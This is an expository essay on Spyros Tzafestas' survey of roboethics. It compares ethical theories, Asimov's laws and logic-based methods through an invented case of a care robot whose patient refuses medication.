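# Spyros Tzafestas' survey of ethical theories for robots and autonomous systems

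## Tzafestas and his survey of robot ethics

Roboethics, or robot ethics, is the branch of applied ethics concerned with the design, use and treatment of robots. The field held its first international symposium in Sanremo, Italy, in 2004, and within about a decade its literature was large enough that an engineer would need a guide to it. Spyros Tzafestas, a control and robotics engineer at the National Technical University of Athens, wrote a survey of the field in the form of a textbook and a shorter review article. The survey introduces the main ethical theories and the ways a designer might build one into a machine, and discusses how much moral responsibility the machine could bear.

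### The author and his texts

Tzafestas was an engineer whose books and articles on robot ethics all date from after his retirement. Born in Corfu in 1939, he studied physics in Athens and control engineering in London and Southampton. He was professor of control systems at Patras from 1973 to 1985, then moved to Athens, where he directed a robotics laboratory until he retired in 2006. The National Technical University of Athens, in *Spyros Tzafestas*, also lists him as founding editor of the Journal of Intelligent and Robotic Systems. His laboratory worked on fuzzy and neural control, robot vision and factory scheduling, according to the university's page *Current Research*. He had died by 2020.

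The main text is Tzafestas' textbook, *Roboethics: A Navigating Overview* (2016). He wanted it to be "of a tutorial nature, convenient for novices", a book that a lecturer could use alongside a robotics course and anyone else could read as a general source. Springer published it in the summer of 2015, despite the 2016 copyright date, in a series that Tzafestas edited.

Three years later he guest-edited a special issue of the journal Information. His call for papers, *ROBOETHICS*, included surgical robots, robot rights and the deliberate abuse of robots. He introduced the issue with a review article, *Roboethics: Fundamental Concepts and Future Prospects* (Tzafestas, 2018). It condensed the textbook, and he writes in the conclusion that the core of the article follows the book's structure. His *Editorial for the Special Issue on "ROBOETHICS"* (Tzafestas, 2018) followed in December and listed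 the field's tasks, from privacy and liability for a robot's mistakes to the philosophical side of ascribing agency and rights to machines.

Two other works belong to the same project. *Systems, Cybernetics, Control, and Automation* (Tzafestas, 2017) treats those four engineering fields similarly, covering background philosophy and then social and ethical questions, and is also intended for engineering courses. *Ethics in robotics and automation* (Tzafestas, 2018) gives a general view of attempts to make robots and automated systems ethical. According to Griffin Almand's summary in a student paper, *Code of Ethics for Robotics*, the article poses thirty questions and divides roboethics into seven branches. Six match the branches in the Information review, and the seventh is the ethics of automation technology.

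These works are surveys, and most of the ideas in them are other people's. In the textbook's opening chapter, Tzafestas covers the thirteen papers of a 2006 special issue of the International Review of Information Ethics, usually in a short paragraph each, and then does the same for about a dozen other works. He seldom says who is right. In the 2018 review, he credits many of his lists to his own textbook, so readers must often check the book to find out who first had an idea.

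### The plan of the book

The first of the textbook's twelve chapters is an introduction, and the next three cover ethics, artificial intelligence and robots, the fields on which Tzafestas thinks roboethics rests. Chapter 5 combines these fields, with sections on programming ethics into a robot, letting a robot learn ethics, and robot rights. The next four chapters cover medical robots, chiefly in surgery; assistive devices such as powered wheelchairs and artificial limbs; social robots; and robots in war. Chapter 10 is about Japan, with a section on legislation, and chapter 11 covers self-driving cars, cyborgs (living beings with mechanical or electrical parts) and privacy. The last chapter is about "mental robots", Tzafestas' term for machines with cognition, intelligence, autonomy, consciousness and conscience.

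The survey's page counts suit its audience. Seven ethical theories are covered in about four pages, which leaves little room to argue that one is better than another. The codes of conduct of engineering bodies take up nearly as much space. Case studies of children and elderly people with social robots, including the robot dog AIBO and the robot seal Paro, fill about thirteen pages, roughly the length of the whole ethics chapter.

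Tzafestas gives industrial robots no chapter because he thinks the standard robotics textbooks already cover them. In a brief passage, he writes that unemployment, the main worry two or three decades earlier, had settled at an acceptable level as new jobs appeared, but he gives no figures. He also says engineers have a duty to press for social support for people who lose their jobs to robots.

In the 2018 review, Tzafestas keeps the applied chapters, makes cars and cyborgs separate branches, and leaves Japan out. He also adds forecasts, including one that robots will be able to compete with humans in all activities by 2040.

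### Reception

George Bekey reviewed the textbook *Roboethics* favourably for Computing Reviews in November 2015. In the passage that Springer reprints on its page for the book, he calls it "a remarkably complete and concise approach" to the field and recommends it for a course on robot ethics, "with additional references", or as a supplement to a robotics course. The call for additional references is fair, given how short the book is. With Patrick Lin and Keith Abney, Bekey had edited *Robot Ethics* (2011), one of the collections that Tzafestas summarises in chapter 1 and describes as very helpful.

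Later authors tend to cite the book in passing. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021), in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, list it among four "key references" on the ethics of intelligent robots, but describe what only the other three contribute. Almand makes more use of Tzafestas, reading his 2018 article on robotics and automation as extending the engineer's duty from behaving well to giving the machine an ethical code. Almand includes such a duty in a proposed code for robotics engineers.

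Nobody seems to have published a sustained critique of the survey, and the book seems to have only one review. Readers looking for the survey's weak points therefore have to check it against the works it draws on.

### Roboethics and machine ethics

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002, according to *ROBOETHICS*, a page from IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona. Tzafestas quotes Veruggio's definition of roboethics as an applied ethics that develops tools which different social groups and beliefs can share, to encourage robotics that advances human society and to help prevent its misuse. All of these tasks fall to people, who make, use or misuse the robots.

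Machine ethics is the attempt to give machines a way to choose ethically acceptable actions. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues report that the philosopher Vincent Müller uses the term for the effort to make robots ethical.

Tzafestas uses "machine ethics" and "roboethics" loosely. In the textbook, he defines machine ethics as computer ethics extended to the design and use of intelligent machines, which makes roboethics a part of it. In the review, he uses "machine ethics" for the code inside the robot. He also treats "roboethics" and "robot ethics" as the same thing, although the same article reproduces a scheme in which Veruggio assigns "roboethics" to philosophy and the humanities and "robot ethics" to science and technology. This makes it harder for a beginner to tell whether he is discussing an engineer's conduct or a machine's, and the two call for different kinds of answer.

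Peter Asaro, whose 2006 paper on what we should want from a robot ethic is one of Tzafestas' main sources, keeps the two apart better. Tzafestas takes from Asaro the three questions that he calls fundamental to the field:

- What does it take for people to behave ethically when they work by means of robots or alongside them?
- How can designers build robots that behave ethically, and could a robot ever be a genuine moral agent?
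- What account can we give of the ethical relationships that people and robots have with each other?

Tzafestas comments that humans are the ethical agents when we ask how they act through robots, while robots are the "ethical beings" when we ask how to design them to act ethically. Under the heading of relationships, he includes the questions of whether robots should have rights, whether it is ethical to make robotic nurses or soldiers, and whether it might be unethical not to build robots that can reason about ethics.

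Asaro's question about design combines two questions, whether a robot behaves acceptably and whether it is a moral agent, and they can have different answers. An automatic brake that stops a car for a pedestrian does the right thing, but nobody considers it a moral agent. A designer can therefore work on making a robot behave acceptably without deciding what the robot is. Tzafestas' list of the views that scientists and engineers hold of robots is compatible with this. Some see robots only as useful machines. Others see them as moral agents that need not have free will, emotions or responsibility, and still others see them as moral patients, beings that deserve at least some moral consideration.

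Tzafestas slightly misstates Asaro in his textbook. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues quote Asaro's three topics as the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Tzafestas changes the third to "the ethics of robot use", which repeats part of the second and loses the idea that people might owe robots anything. The error is minor, since he gives robot rights a section in chapter 5, but it is a reason to check the original papers on any point that matters.

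### Three layers of robot ethics

Tzafestas also divides roboethics into three layers, a scheme he credits to Veruggio and two co-authors. The layers are the ethical theory or theories that people adopt, the code of ethics they embed in the robot, and what he calls subjective morality, which arises when a robot "equipped with a conscience" selects ethical actions for itself.

The division is useful because one layer can fail while the others are sound, and a critic who says only that a robot "has the wrong ethics" has not identified what needs fixing. Suppose a team agrees that its robot should do the most good for everyone affected. The programmers may still write code that measures the good badly. Or the code may implement the theory correctly, but the robot, once it starts choosing for itself, may act in ways its programmers never intended.

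The layers differ in how far they have been realized, though. People have adopted ethical theories for a very long time, but in the textbook Tzafestas thinks it would be "very difficult (if not impossible)" to describe ethics precisely enough to program it fully into a robot. A robot with a conscience was still hypothetical when he wrote, and in the older scheme of Veruggio's that he reproduces, the robot's own ethics mostly belongs to science fiction. Tzafestas gives consciousness and conscience a short section in the book's last chapter, and in the review he does not explain what would count as a robot having a conscience.

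### Preventing harm, and the minimum an ethical robot needs

Tzafestas writes that the primary concern of roboethics is to make sure that a robot does no harm. He considers specifying the moral status of robots, resolving human dilemmas and studying ethical theories secondary. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues quote Asaro expressing a similar view, that the overarching interest of the field should be the practical one of "preventing robots from doing harm".

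Tzafestas argues that more intelligent and autonomous robots will need more advanced safety controls. He adds that the dangers are no different in kind from those of factories, chemical processes or weapons. He also insists that checking each robot and each person separately is not enough, because humans and robots form one system that someone must examine as a whole. This idea comes from systems theory, the subject of his 2017 book.

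This ranking makes sense. Engineers cannot wait for philosophers to agree on what a moral agent is before they finish a robot, and they already know a good deal about machines that crush or burn people. But harm is only partly a technical notion. Surgeons cut their patients open. Weapons are built to injure, and people disagree about whom they may injure and who decides. Tzafestas himself gives the example of a social robot that can distress a patient with dementia when it is taken away for repair. Deciding which of these harms a designer must prevent requires some view of what we owe to people, which is the subject of the ethical theories he ranks second.

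They return in his next step. At minimum, he writes, an ethical robot needs:

- the ability to predict the results of its own actions or inactions;
- a set of ethical rules against which to evaluate each possible action and its consequences;
- a mechanism for selecting the most ethical action.

Tzafestas names no source for the list and does not apply it to a case, but one of his own examples illustrates it. A robot therapist is leading a patient through an exercise, and the patient, tired or in pain, wants to stop. Tzafestas observes that a human therapist would accept this but a robot might not. The robot would have to predict the likely results of continuing, perhaps an injury, and of stopping, perhaps a slower recovery. It would also need rules that apply to those outcomes. Medical ethics, as he presents it, offers at least two: respect the patient's right to refuse treatment, and act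 in the patient's best interest. These may conflict here, so the robot would also need a procedure for choosing one action. The requirement to predict has to include inaction because ignoring the patient's request would also be a choice.

The phrase "most ethical" in the list implies a ranking, which favours theories that weigh outcomes. A calculation of total benefit ranks every option, whereas a rule against deceiving patients only separates forbidden actions from permitted ones. A designer who takes the requirements literally must therefore lean towards theories that weigh outcomes or add a method of ranking to a duty-based theory. The demand for a set of rules also suits a programmed robot better than one that learns its conduct from experience. The list does not mention consciousness or free will, so a machine could satisfy every requirement while people still disagreed about whether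 the machine, its maker or its owner was responsible for its actions.

The rules themselves still have to come from somewhere, and for that the designer needs an ethical theory.

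## Choosing an ethical theory for a robot

In the second chapter of his textbook, Tzafestas gives designers seven theories to choose from: virtue ethics, deontology, utilitarianism, justice as fairness, egoism, value-based theory and case-based theory. In his 2018 review, he describes virtue ethics, deontology and utilitarianism in only a few sentences each, names justice as fairness, value-based theory and case-based theory without explaining them, and leaves out egoism. He does not recommend any of the theories, so a designer has to work out what each would require of a machine.

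### A patient who refuses a dose

An invented example makes the theories easier to compare. A care robot brings a patient medicine, and the patient refuses it. The robot can ask again later, call the nurse, or hide the drug in the patient's food. In the made-up figures below, positive numbers stand for benefit and negative numbers for harm.

| Option | Possible results | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
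| Accept the refusal and ask again later | 90% chance of +5, 10% chance of −40 | 0.5 |
| Call the nurse | −1 for the patient and −1 for the nurse | −2 |
| Hide the drug in food | 95% chance of +5, 5% chance of −20 | 3.75 |

If the robot waits, the patient will probably take the medicine later, but might become seriously ill first. Hiding the drug usually works, though the patient may find it and stop eating. The nurse's visit removes the danger but annoys the patient and interrupts the nurse. The expected total for each option is the sum of its results, each multiplied by its probability. For waiting, that is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 40 = 0.5.

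### Utilitarianism

Utilitarians judge an act by the total good it produces for everyone it affects. Tzafestas credits the theory to John Stuart Mill and calls its measure "net expected utility", which the last column of the table shows. A utilitarian robot would therefore hide the drug. It would wait only if the chance of serious illness fell below about 3%.

To reason like this, Tzafestas writes, a robot must be able to describe every situation in the world, produce alternative actions, and evaluate how good each outcome is. It must also be able to predict results, which he requires of any ethical robot. His list closely follows one in *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips, 1991), a short paper by a computer scientist at Boston College. Gips asked only for a way to describe "the situation in the world", meaning the one the robot is in. That is already hard, and describing "every situation",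 as Tzafestas requires, is impossible.

Evaluation is the ethical part of the list, and Gips sees "a tremendous problem of measurement" there. Nobody knows how to predict happiness in units that a program can add, or even compare between people. In the table, a patient's −1 is just assumed to equal a nurse's −1. Utilitarians also disagree about what to measure. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) contrasts Mill, who ranked some kinds of happiness above others, with Jeremy Bentham, who held that equal quantities of pleasure were equally good.

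Small errors in prediction can also change the choice. Suppose the designer forbids the robot to hide drugs, so it can only wait or call the nurse. If p is the chance of serious illness, waiting is worth 5(1 − p) − 40p, or 5 − 45p. This falls below −2, the value of calling the nurse, once p passes 7/45, or about 16%. The robot's estimate in the example was 10%, so an error of six percentage points would reverse its decision. A robot with a utility function has to run Bentham's calculation to make each decision, whereas Bentham, as Bench-Capon notes, meant it as a standard for judging actions and did not expect people to run it before every moral judgement.

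A utilitarian can still argue against hiding the drug. The table includes only one patient and one nurse, but other patients may hear about the trick and start to distrust their own meals. If that distrust lowered the score for hiding the drug by more than 3.25 points, waiting would score higher. Rule utilitarians, who judge general rules by their consequences rather than each act, could say that a rule allowing care robots to drug food would do more harm than good. Bench-Capon reports that people often associate rule utilitarianism with Mill. In both arguments, the patient is protected only as long as the numbers favor it.

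### Deontology

Deontologists judge an act by the duties or principles it follows, whatever its results. Tzafestas attributes the theory to Immanuel Kant and adds that a person who acts rightly must be motivated by universal principles that treat everyone with respect. This is fair to Kant, but the review omits his test for identifying duties. His categorical imperative is to act only on a maxim, or personal policy, that you could will to be a universal law. Gips illustrates it with a promise that the speaker intends to break. If everyone made such promises, nobody would believe promises, and making one would achieve nothing.

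Hiding the drug fails the test in much the same way. If carers hid drugs in food whenever a patient refused them, patients would stop trusting their food, and the trick would no longer work. A robot with a duty not to deceive must therefore reject the option that scores highest in the table.

The requirement about motives is hard to apply to present-day robots, which hardly act out of respect for anyone. Bench-Capon solves this by having the designer find the rules and build the robot for the sake of the moral law, while the robot merely follows the rules. That seems sensible for a care robot, because its patients need it to behave well whether or not it has good motives.

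A rule-following robot has to recognise what kind of act it is about to perform, though it does not need to measure happiness. For example, crushing a tablet into a patient's yoghurt is help if the patient asked for it, but deception if the patient does not know. Tzafestas lists how robots can determine "the correct description of an action" among the field's open questions.

A robot that is forbidden to deceive must still decide whether to wait or call the nurse. A duty to respect the patient's refusal favours waiting, while a duty to prevent harm favours calling. To apply the duty to prevent harm, the robot must estimate how likely the harm is, so even a deontological robot needs some of the predictions a utilitarian robot uses.

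### Virtue ethics

Virtue ethicists judge the character of the person who acts. Tzafestas accurately summarises virtue ethics as an account of the character a person needs to live well. But he misrepresents Aristotle in his paragraph on utilitarianism, where he says the greatest good in the Aristotelian sense means "well-being (pleasure or happiness)".

*Eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for the highest good, is usually translated as "happiness", although "flourishing" is often closer. "Pleasure" is a mistranslation. In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that "men of the most vulgar type" identify the good with pleasure, though he grants that they have some ground for it. According to *Aristotle's Ethics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we desire the highest good only for itself. Pleasure does not qualify, because people also choose it for the sake of *eudaimonia*. On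 the reading in *Aristotle's Virtue Ethics*, *eudaimonia* includes pleasure, honour, reason and the virtues.

A designer who followed Tzafestas' gloss could build a robot that scores its patients' pleasure, and that robot could score well by keeping them sedated and content. But a sedated patient cannot live Aristotle's good life, which is one of activity in accordance with virtue.

A virtuous carer would probably respond to the refused dose by sitting down and asking why. The tablet may be hard to swallow, or the patient may be frightened of it, and none of the three options in the table includes finding out. An honest carer would not hide the drug either. But honesty and kindness do not determine whether a 10% risk is low enough to justify waiting, since a kind carer could reasonably decide either way.

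Aristotle left such decisions to practical wisdom, which people acquire through experience. He thought we become just by doing just acts, and Gips sees a resemblance to AI systems that learn from training instead of abstract theory. To learn this way, a robot would need many examples of good care and some way to judge which features of a new situation matter. Bench-Capon surveyed the field and found many programs based on utilitarian or deontological ethics, but few if any based on virtue ethics.

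### Justice as fairness

John Rawls' theory is about the rules people would choose for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Häyry (2018) describes these rules as the principles of justice that should prevail in their societies. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* condenses the principles into two: as much freedom for each person as is compatible with the freedom of others, and a distribution of wealth that does the most for the worst off.

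Because Rawls was writing about institutions, his theory doesn't directly settle a case with one patient and one dose. It is more useful when the nurse is alone at night with twenty patients. Each call from a robot then takes the nurse away from someone else, and the designer can ask what rule for calling the nurse the patients would accept if they did not know which bed they would occupy. They would probably want the nurse to go first to whoever was in most danger. To follow that rule, a robot would need to know about the other patients, and a robot at a single bedside may not have that information.

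### Sacrificing one person for others

Rawls also objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". A person may sensibly accept pain today for a greater benefit tomorrow, but utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, where one person suffers and another benefits. The philosopher Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, uses this objection against robots that would treat humans on utilitarian principles. He gives the familiar example of a doctor who kills one healthy but lonely person and uses the organs to save five others. A utilitarian calculation favours the killing if the five would have more happiness than the one. Grau thinks the killing violates the victim's rights, whether a human or a robot does it.

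Grau is less worried about another common objection, that utilitarianism demands too much of the person acting. Bernard Williams complained that a man should not need an impartial justification before saving his wife rather than a stranger. Grau finds a similar complaint in the film *I, Robot*, where a robot rescues a detective with a 45% chance of survival instead of a girl with an 11% chance. On those odds, a utilitarian would try to save the girl only if they valued her survival more than four times as highly as the detective's. The detective objects to the calculation itself. But a designer can build a robot without a spouse, personal projects or a life of its own to give up, so Grau thinks robots may escape Williams' objection. He would even have sentient robots without individual identities treat one another on utilitarian principles.

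This is a strong reason not to let a robot sacrifice one patient for others. It does not settle which theory the robot should use instead, or what to do when every option leaves somebody worse off, as when two patients need the same nurse. It also does not rule out hiding the drug, since nearly all the benefit and harm fall on the same patient. A designer who wants to rule that out needs an objection to deception or paternalism. Grau mentions paternalism only in a footnote, where he accepts the complaint but suggests that much of the offence comes from paternalists who do not really have our interests at heart.

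Gips considers changing the utilitarian calculation instead. He writes the value of a situation as Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the well-being of person i and wᵢ is the weight the robot gives to that person. Classical utilitarians give everyone the same weight. Gips proposes higher weights for people who are less well off or less happy, to address the objection that equal weights can be unjust.

The proposal makes little difference to the care robot. If the patient counts twice as much as the nurse, waiting scores 1, calling the nurse scores −3, and hiding the drug scores 7.5. The ranking stays the same, and no positive weights can change it, because the patient bears all the effects of both waiting and hiding the drug. The only change is that the robot would switch from waiting to calling the nurse at a risk of about 14% instead of 16%.

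Giving extra weight to the worse-off may not protect Grau's victim either. Five people who need organs are in worse health than the victim, so extra weight for poor health would strengthen the case for killing. Extra weight for unhappiness might help the victim, who is lonely, but a large enough benefit to the others would still outweigh the harm to the victim. Gips does not say how much extra weight the worse-off should get, or whether the robot should judge who is worse off by health, happiness or money.

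### Egoism, value-based theory and case-based theory

Gips expresses egoism with the same formula by giving the egoist a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, which he says "eases the calculations". If the egoist were a robot with no well-being of its own, every option would score zero. A designer could give the weight of 1 to the robot's owner instead, but a care robot would then do whatever suited the care home that owned it. These problems may be why Tzafestas dropped egoism from the review, though he does not give a reason.

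For value-based theory, Tzafestas relies on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought people could test their values against experience, much as they test other beliefs. In his view, wanting something is only a start, and we also have to consider what we must give up to get it and what it leads to. A robot following Dewey would need to know what the patient cares about and observe what happens when it acts on that knowledge. If the medicine causes drowsiness and the patient wants to be awake for a visitor, waiting until the evening to give it may protect the patient's health without spoiling the visit.

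But values can conflict, and someone has to rank them. Bench-Capon illustrates this with a version of the fable of the ant and the grasshopper in which software agents choose between working and playing through the summer. Playing brings pleasure now but risks starvation in winter. If only pleasure counts, a short and merry life may be the better choice. To get a firmer ranking, Bench-Capon turns to Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which puts food before self-fulfilment. A care robot following such a hierarchy would put the dose before the visitor, and the patient might reasonably reject that ranking.

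Case-based theory, or casuistry, starts from particular cases on which people agree. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, whose history of casuistry Tzafestas cites, defended comparing a new case with settled ones to find the closest match. A robot would need a stock of such cases and a way to measure resemblance. If it recorded only refusals, it would class a patient refusing a vitamin with one refusing insulin, though a nurse would treat the two very differently.

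### Several principles at once in health care

Medicine has long mixed these approaches. According to *Theory and Bioethics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about bioethics avoid applying a grand theory directly and work with cases, mid-level principles or something in between. In his chapter and article sections on medical robots, Tzafestas does the same. Tzafestas writes that every decision in medical ethics should involve at least six principles:

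- autonomy, the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment;
- beneficence, acting in the patient's best interest;
- non-maleficence, or first doing no harm;
- justice in distributing scarce resources and deciding who gets which treatment;
- truthfulness, including the patient's right to know the whole truth;
- dignity.

Tzafestas calls the list the "Georgetown Mantra", a name that normally refers to four principles Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made famous in the 1970s. Truthfulness and dignity are additions, and they are useful here because hiding the drug violates both, as well as autonomy. Waiting respects the patient's refusal but carries some risk of harm. Calling the nurse reduces that risk but raises a question of justice if other patients are waiting. The principles are a good checklist for the robot's designer, but Tzafestas does not rank them.

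To apply the principle of autonomy, the robot also has to determine whether its patient is competent, because that affects whose refusal counts. Tzafestas writes that when a patient has cognitive problems, the right to make decisions passes to the person legally and ethically responsible for the patient's treatment.

For assistive devices such as wheelchairs and artificial limbs, Tzafestas spreads the principles over four levels of decision:

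1. The client and the professional choose a proper device. Supplying the wrong one violates non-maleficence, and autonomy, beneficence and justice apply too.
2. Therapists from different disciplines cooperate to plan the best programme for the client.
3. The institution provides effective, reliable and cost-effective devices. Justice has the highest priority here.
4. Society and its lawmakers use the available resources to achieve the best technology and practice.

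The scheme is helpful because a robot's designer controls only part of what it covers. A well-made wheelchair does nothing for someone whose clinic cannot afford it, and Tzafestas is right to treat access to scarce care as a matter for institutions. But in the same part of the review, he also calls the safety of users a matter "of the greatest importance". If a clinic can buy either ten basic powered wheelchairs or four with better collision sensors, buying the ten seems more just but less safe, and Tzafestas does not say whether justice or safety should take priority.

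He does not define a just distribution either. One approach, from Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* (2021), is to prioritize a fair allocation procedure instead of deciding directly who should get what. The clinic would still have to choose between the wheelchairs, but its patients would have a fair say in how it chose.

### Combining theories

Tzafestas argues that combining ethical theories is sometimes more effective than relying on one, because in a changing world it is very difficult or even impossible to cover every situation with the principles of a single theory. The care robot example supports his argument. A duty not to deceive rules out the hidden drug, considering expected benefit helps the robot choose between waiting and calling, and justice matters when several patients need the nurse.

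Tzafestas advises combining utilitarianism with deontology, but two designers who follow this advice can build robots that act differently when the theories disagree. If a designer uses duties to rule out options and then picks the permitted option with the highest total utility, the robot waits. If the designer instead picks the option with the highest total utility and consults duties only to break ties, the robot deceives its patient by hiding the drug.

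Tzafestas lists conflicting rules among the questions the field must address, and mentions that some authors treat duties as prima facie, meaning that each holds unless a more important one overrides it. This describes the conflict, but a robot also needs to know which duty is more important. Gips discusses a test from the philosopher Bernard Gert, which says that you may break a moral rule only if an impartial rational person could publicly advocate allowing it. It is hard to imagine such a person publicly allowing care robots to drug the food of competent adults. But Gips admits the test would be "tough to implement".

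*Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) offers a more practical answer. It describes how Nao, a small humanoid robot, was programmed for almost the same situation. Nao reminds a patient to take medication and has to balance the benefit of the drug, the harm of missing it and the patient's autonomy. A learning program derived a rule for conflicts from cases in which people had judged the right decision. Under this rule, the robot should challenge the patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

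A physician tells the robot how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon. If the patient refuses a dose, the robot accepts this for a while, reminds the patient again as the danger grows, and notifies the physician once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. This is better than a single choice between waiting and calling for help, because the right moment to call depends on the drug. Tzafestas' advice lacks such a rule.

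The Andersons' rule, though, covers only three duties, assumes a competent adult, and is used to choose among a few options that do not seem to include hiding the drug. They argue that ethicists would agree about most situations in such a limited setting. The Andersons think machines should not make autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. On that view, many choices would stay with people, since there is still little agreement on robot ethics in general. In *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543*, Kuipers (2026) introduces a university course on the subject by telling students that there is little consensus yet about "the right questions, or their answers".

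## Building the theory into the robot: top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Tzafestas describes two basic methods for building a chosen ethical theory into a robot. In a top-down approach, the designer programs the theory's rules or calculations into the robot in advance. In a bottom-up approach, the robot acquires ethical behaviour through learning and experience. His textbook chapter on these methods has about four pages on the first and two on the second. He also recommends a hybrid of the two, but the review covers it in only one sentence.

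### Two meanings of "top-down"

Control engineers already used "top-down" to mean breaking a task into simpler sub-tasks and arranging these in a hierarchy. In ethics, Tzafestas explains, it means taking a theory specified beforehand and working out what it implies in particular situations. He thinks robots should combine the two top-down methods, but he does not show how.

A care robot's evening round might break down into fetching the tablets, finding the patient, offering the dose, dealing with a refusal and recording the result. A duty not to deceive also breaks down, into rules against lying about what a tablet is and against putting it in food without telling the patient. The program has to connect these rules to the steps they govern. If a separate part of the program prepares the patient's yoghurt and has no information about the refusal, it can't apply a rule against hiding refused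 drugs.

### Asimov's laws and an alternative for engineers

The best-known rules for robots come from "Runaround", a short story that Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Tzafestas calls them the first deontological system for robots. In order of priority, and including the law that Asimov added later, they are:

- Law Zero: a robot may not harm humanity, or let humanity come to harm by doing nothing.
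- First Law: a robot may not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
- Second Law: a robot must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law.
- Third Law: a robot must protect itself unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's laws work badly for the patient who refuses a dose. In the example's figures, waiting carries a 10% chance of serious illness. If that counts as letting a human come to harm, the First Law forbids waiting. It also overrides the patient's order to go away, which falls under the Second Law. The robot would have to call the nurse, even if the risk were one in a thousand. On a night with no nurse, hiding the drug would if anything fit the laws better than waiting, because it is less risky and none of the laws mentions deception. Law Zero puts humanity above any individual, so it again allows the sacrifice of one person for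 many, which Grau objected to.

Tzafestas comments that Asimov's laws assume a robot intelligent enough to apply them in every situation, however complex. Gips objects that they are "laws for slaves" and wants robots that behave more like equals. That seems a strange aim for a robot that dispenses medication, and Bench-Capon argues that even the Third Law protects the robot as somebody's property.

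In 2009 two American researchers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, rewrote the laws. Tzafestas reports that they found Asimov's version centred on the robot and wanted to remind roboticists of their professional responsibilities. Their alternatives run roughly as follows:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
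2. A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and keeps to the first two laws.

Under the second law, a nurse could tell the care robot to skip a dose, but a visitor could not. Under the third, a robot that called the nurse would also have to report which drug the patient had refused and when. Tzafestas thinks these laws are more feasible than Asimov's with current technology, and he is right, mainly because they require less of the machine. The first law binds the manufacturer and the care home, not the robot, so it belongs to roboethics rather than machine ethics. It also relies on existing standards, which may not cover a robot that has to decide whether to respect a refusal.

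### Longer lists of rules

A longer list of rules can cover deception, which Asimov's laws leave out. Bernard Gert proposed ten rules. Five forbid killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving people of freedom or pleasure. The other five require people not to deceive or cheat, to keep promises, to obey the law and to do their duty. Tzafestas cites Gert and Gips as examples of multi-rule systems, though Gips only presents Gert's rules.

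The more rules a robot has, the more often they conflict. Gips imagines a robot that makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause someone pain. The usual answer is to treat the rules as prima facie duties. Tzafestas refers to Bringsjord for this idea, but Gips credits the philosopher W. D. Ross, who published it in 1930. Gips also mentions a dispute over whether some conflicts have no solution. If some have none, ranking the duties won't resolve every conflict, and the robot needs a safe default, such as calling a human.

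The simplest way to program a prohibition is to delete the forbidden action from the robot's options. Bench-Capon describes systems that work like this, including a computerised version of a Barcelona fish market, where software agents can only make legal moves. A care robot built this way could not hide drugs if that option had been removed. The drawback is that the designer has to foresee every exception, such as a car needing to cross the centre line to avoid a pedestrian.

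### Proving that an act is permissible

A robot with a deleted option also has no record of the rule behind the deletion, so it cannot explain itself. The logician Selmer Bringsjord wanted much more than this. Tzafestas takes three conditions from him for an ethically correct robot:

1. It takes only permissible actions.
2. It performs every relevant obligatory action, subject to ties and conflicts.
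3. It, or a system overseeing it, can prove that an action is permissible, obligatory or forbidden, and can explain the proof in ordinary English.

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, describe a way to meet such conditions. People choose an ethical code, and programmers translate it into deontic logic, which has symbols for "ought" and "may". They add general truths about time and action, and facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. A theorem-proving program then checks each action. If the check is inconclusive, the robot stops and waits for people to settle the question.

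Their example has two robots in an intensive care unit. The first could end a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people. The second could delay another patient's costly pain medication to save the hospital money. Of four candidate codes, one requires the first robot to end life support, and a harsher version also requires the second to delay the medication. A third forbids the delay but does not mention life support. The fourth forbids both acts. The researchers check whether they can prove that each code leads to the best outcome, in which neither robot does harm. Only the fourth passes. The third fails because it does not forbid ending life support, an omission that the check lets designers find before the robots are switched on.

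The method gives assurance that the robot's conduct follows from its code, but the proof does not show that the fourth code is right. People decided which outcome was best and wrote a code that forbids everything else. Bringsjord and colleagues prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail on the next case.

They admit three difficulties. One is speed, although they expected no application to need more than about four million formulas and thought computers could cope with that. Another is that the method is useless where nobody can state the ethical code. The third comes from a paradox of the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which they illustrate with a surgeon called Jones:

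1. Jones ought to perform life-saving surgery.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones performs the surgery, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If Jones does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. Jones does not perform it.

All four could easily be true of a real hospital. But in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient and the last two imply that he ought not to, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so a robot reasoning this way could prove any act permissible as soon as one person neglected a duty. Bringsjord and colleagues were working on logics that avoid this problem. A care robot would need such a logic because nurses sometimes fail to come when called.

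### Predicting and weighing consequences

The other top-down method is to program the robot to calculate what to do. Following Gips, Tzafestas lists four requirements for a consequentialist robot: it must describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict the result of each and evaluate the results. The robot performs the action with the best result and then repeats these steps, any of which can go wrong.

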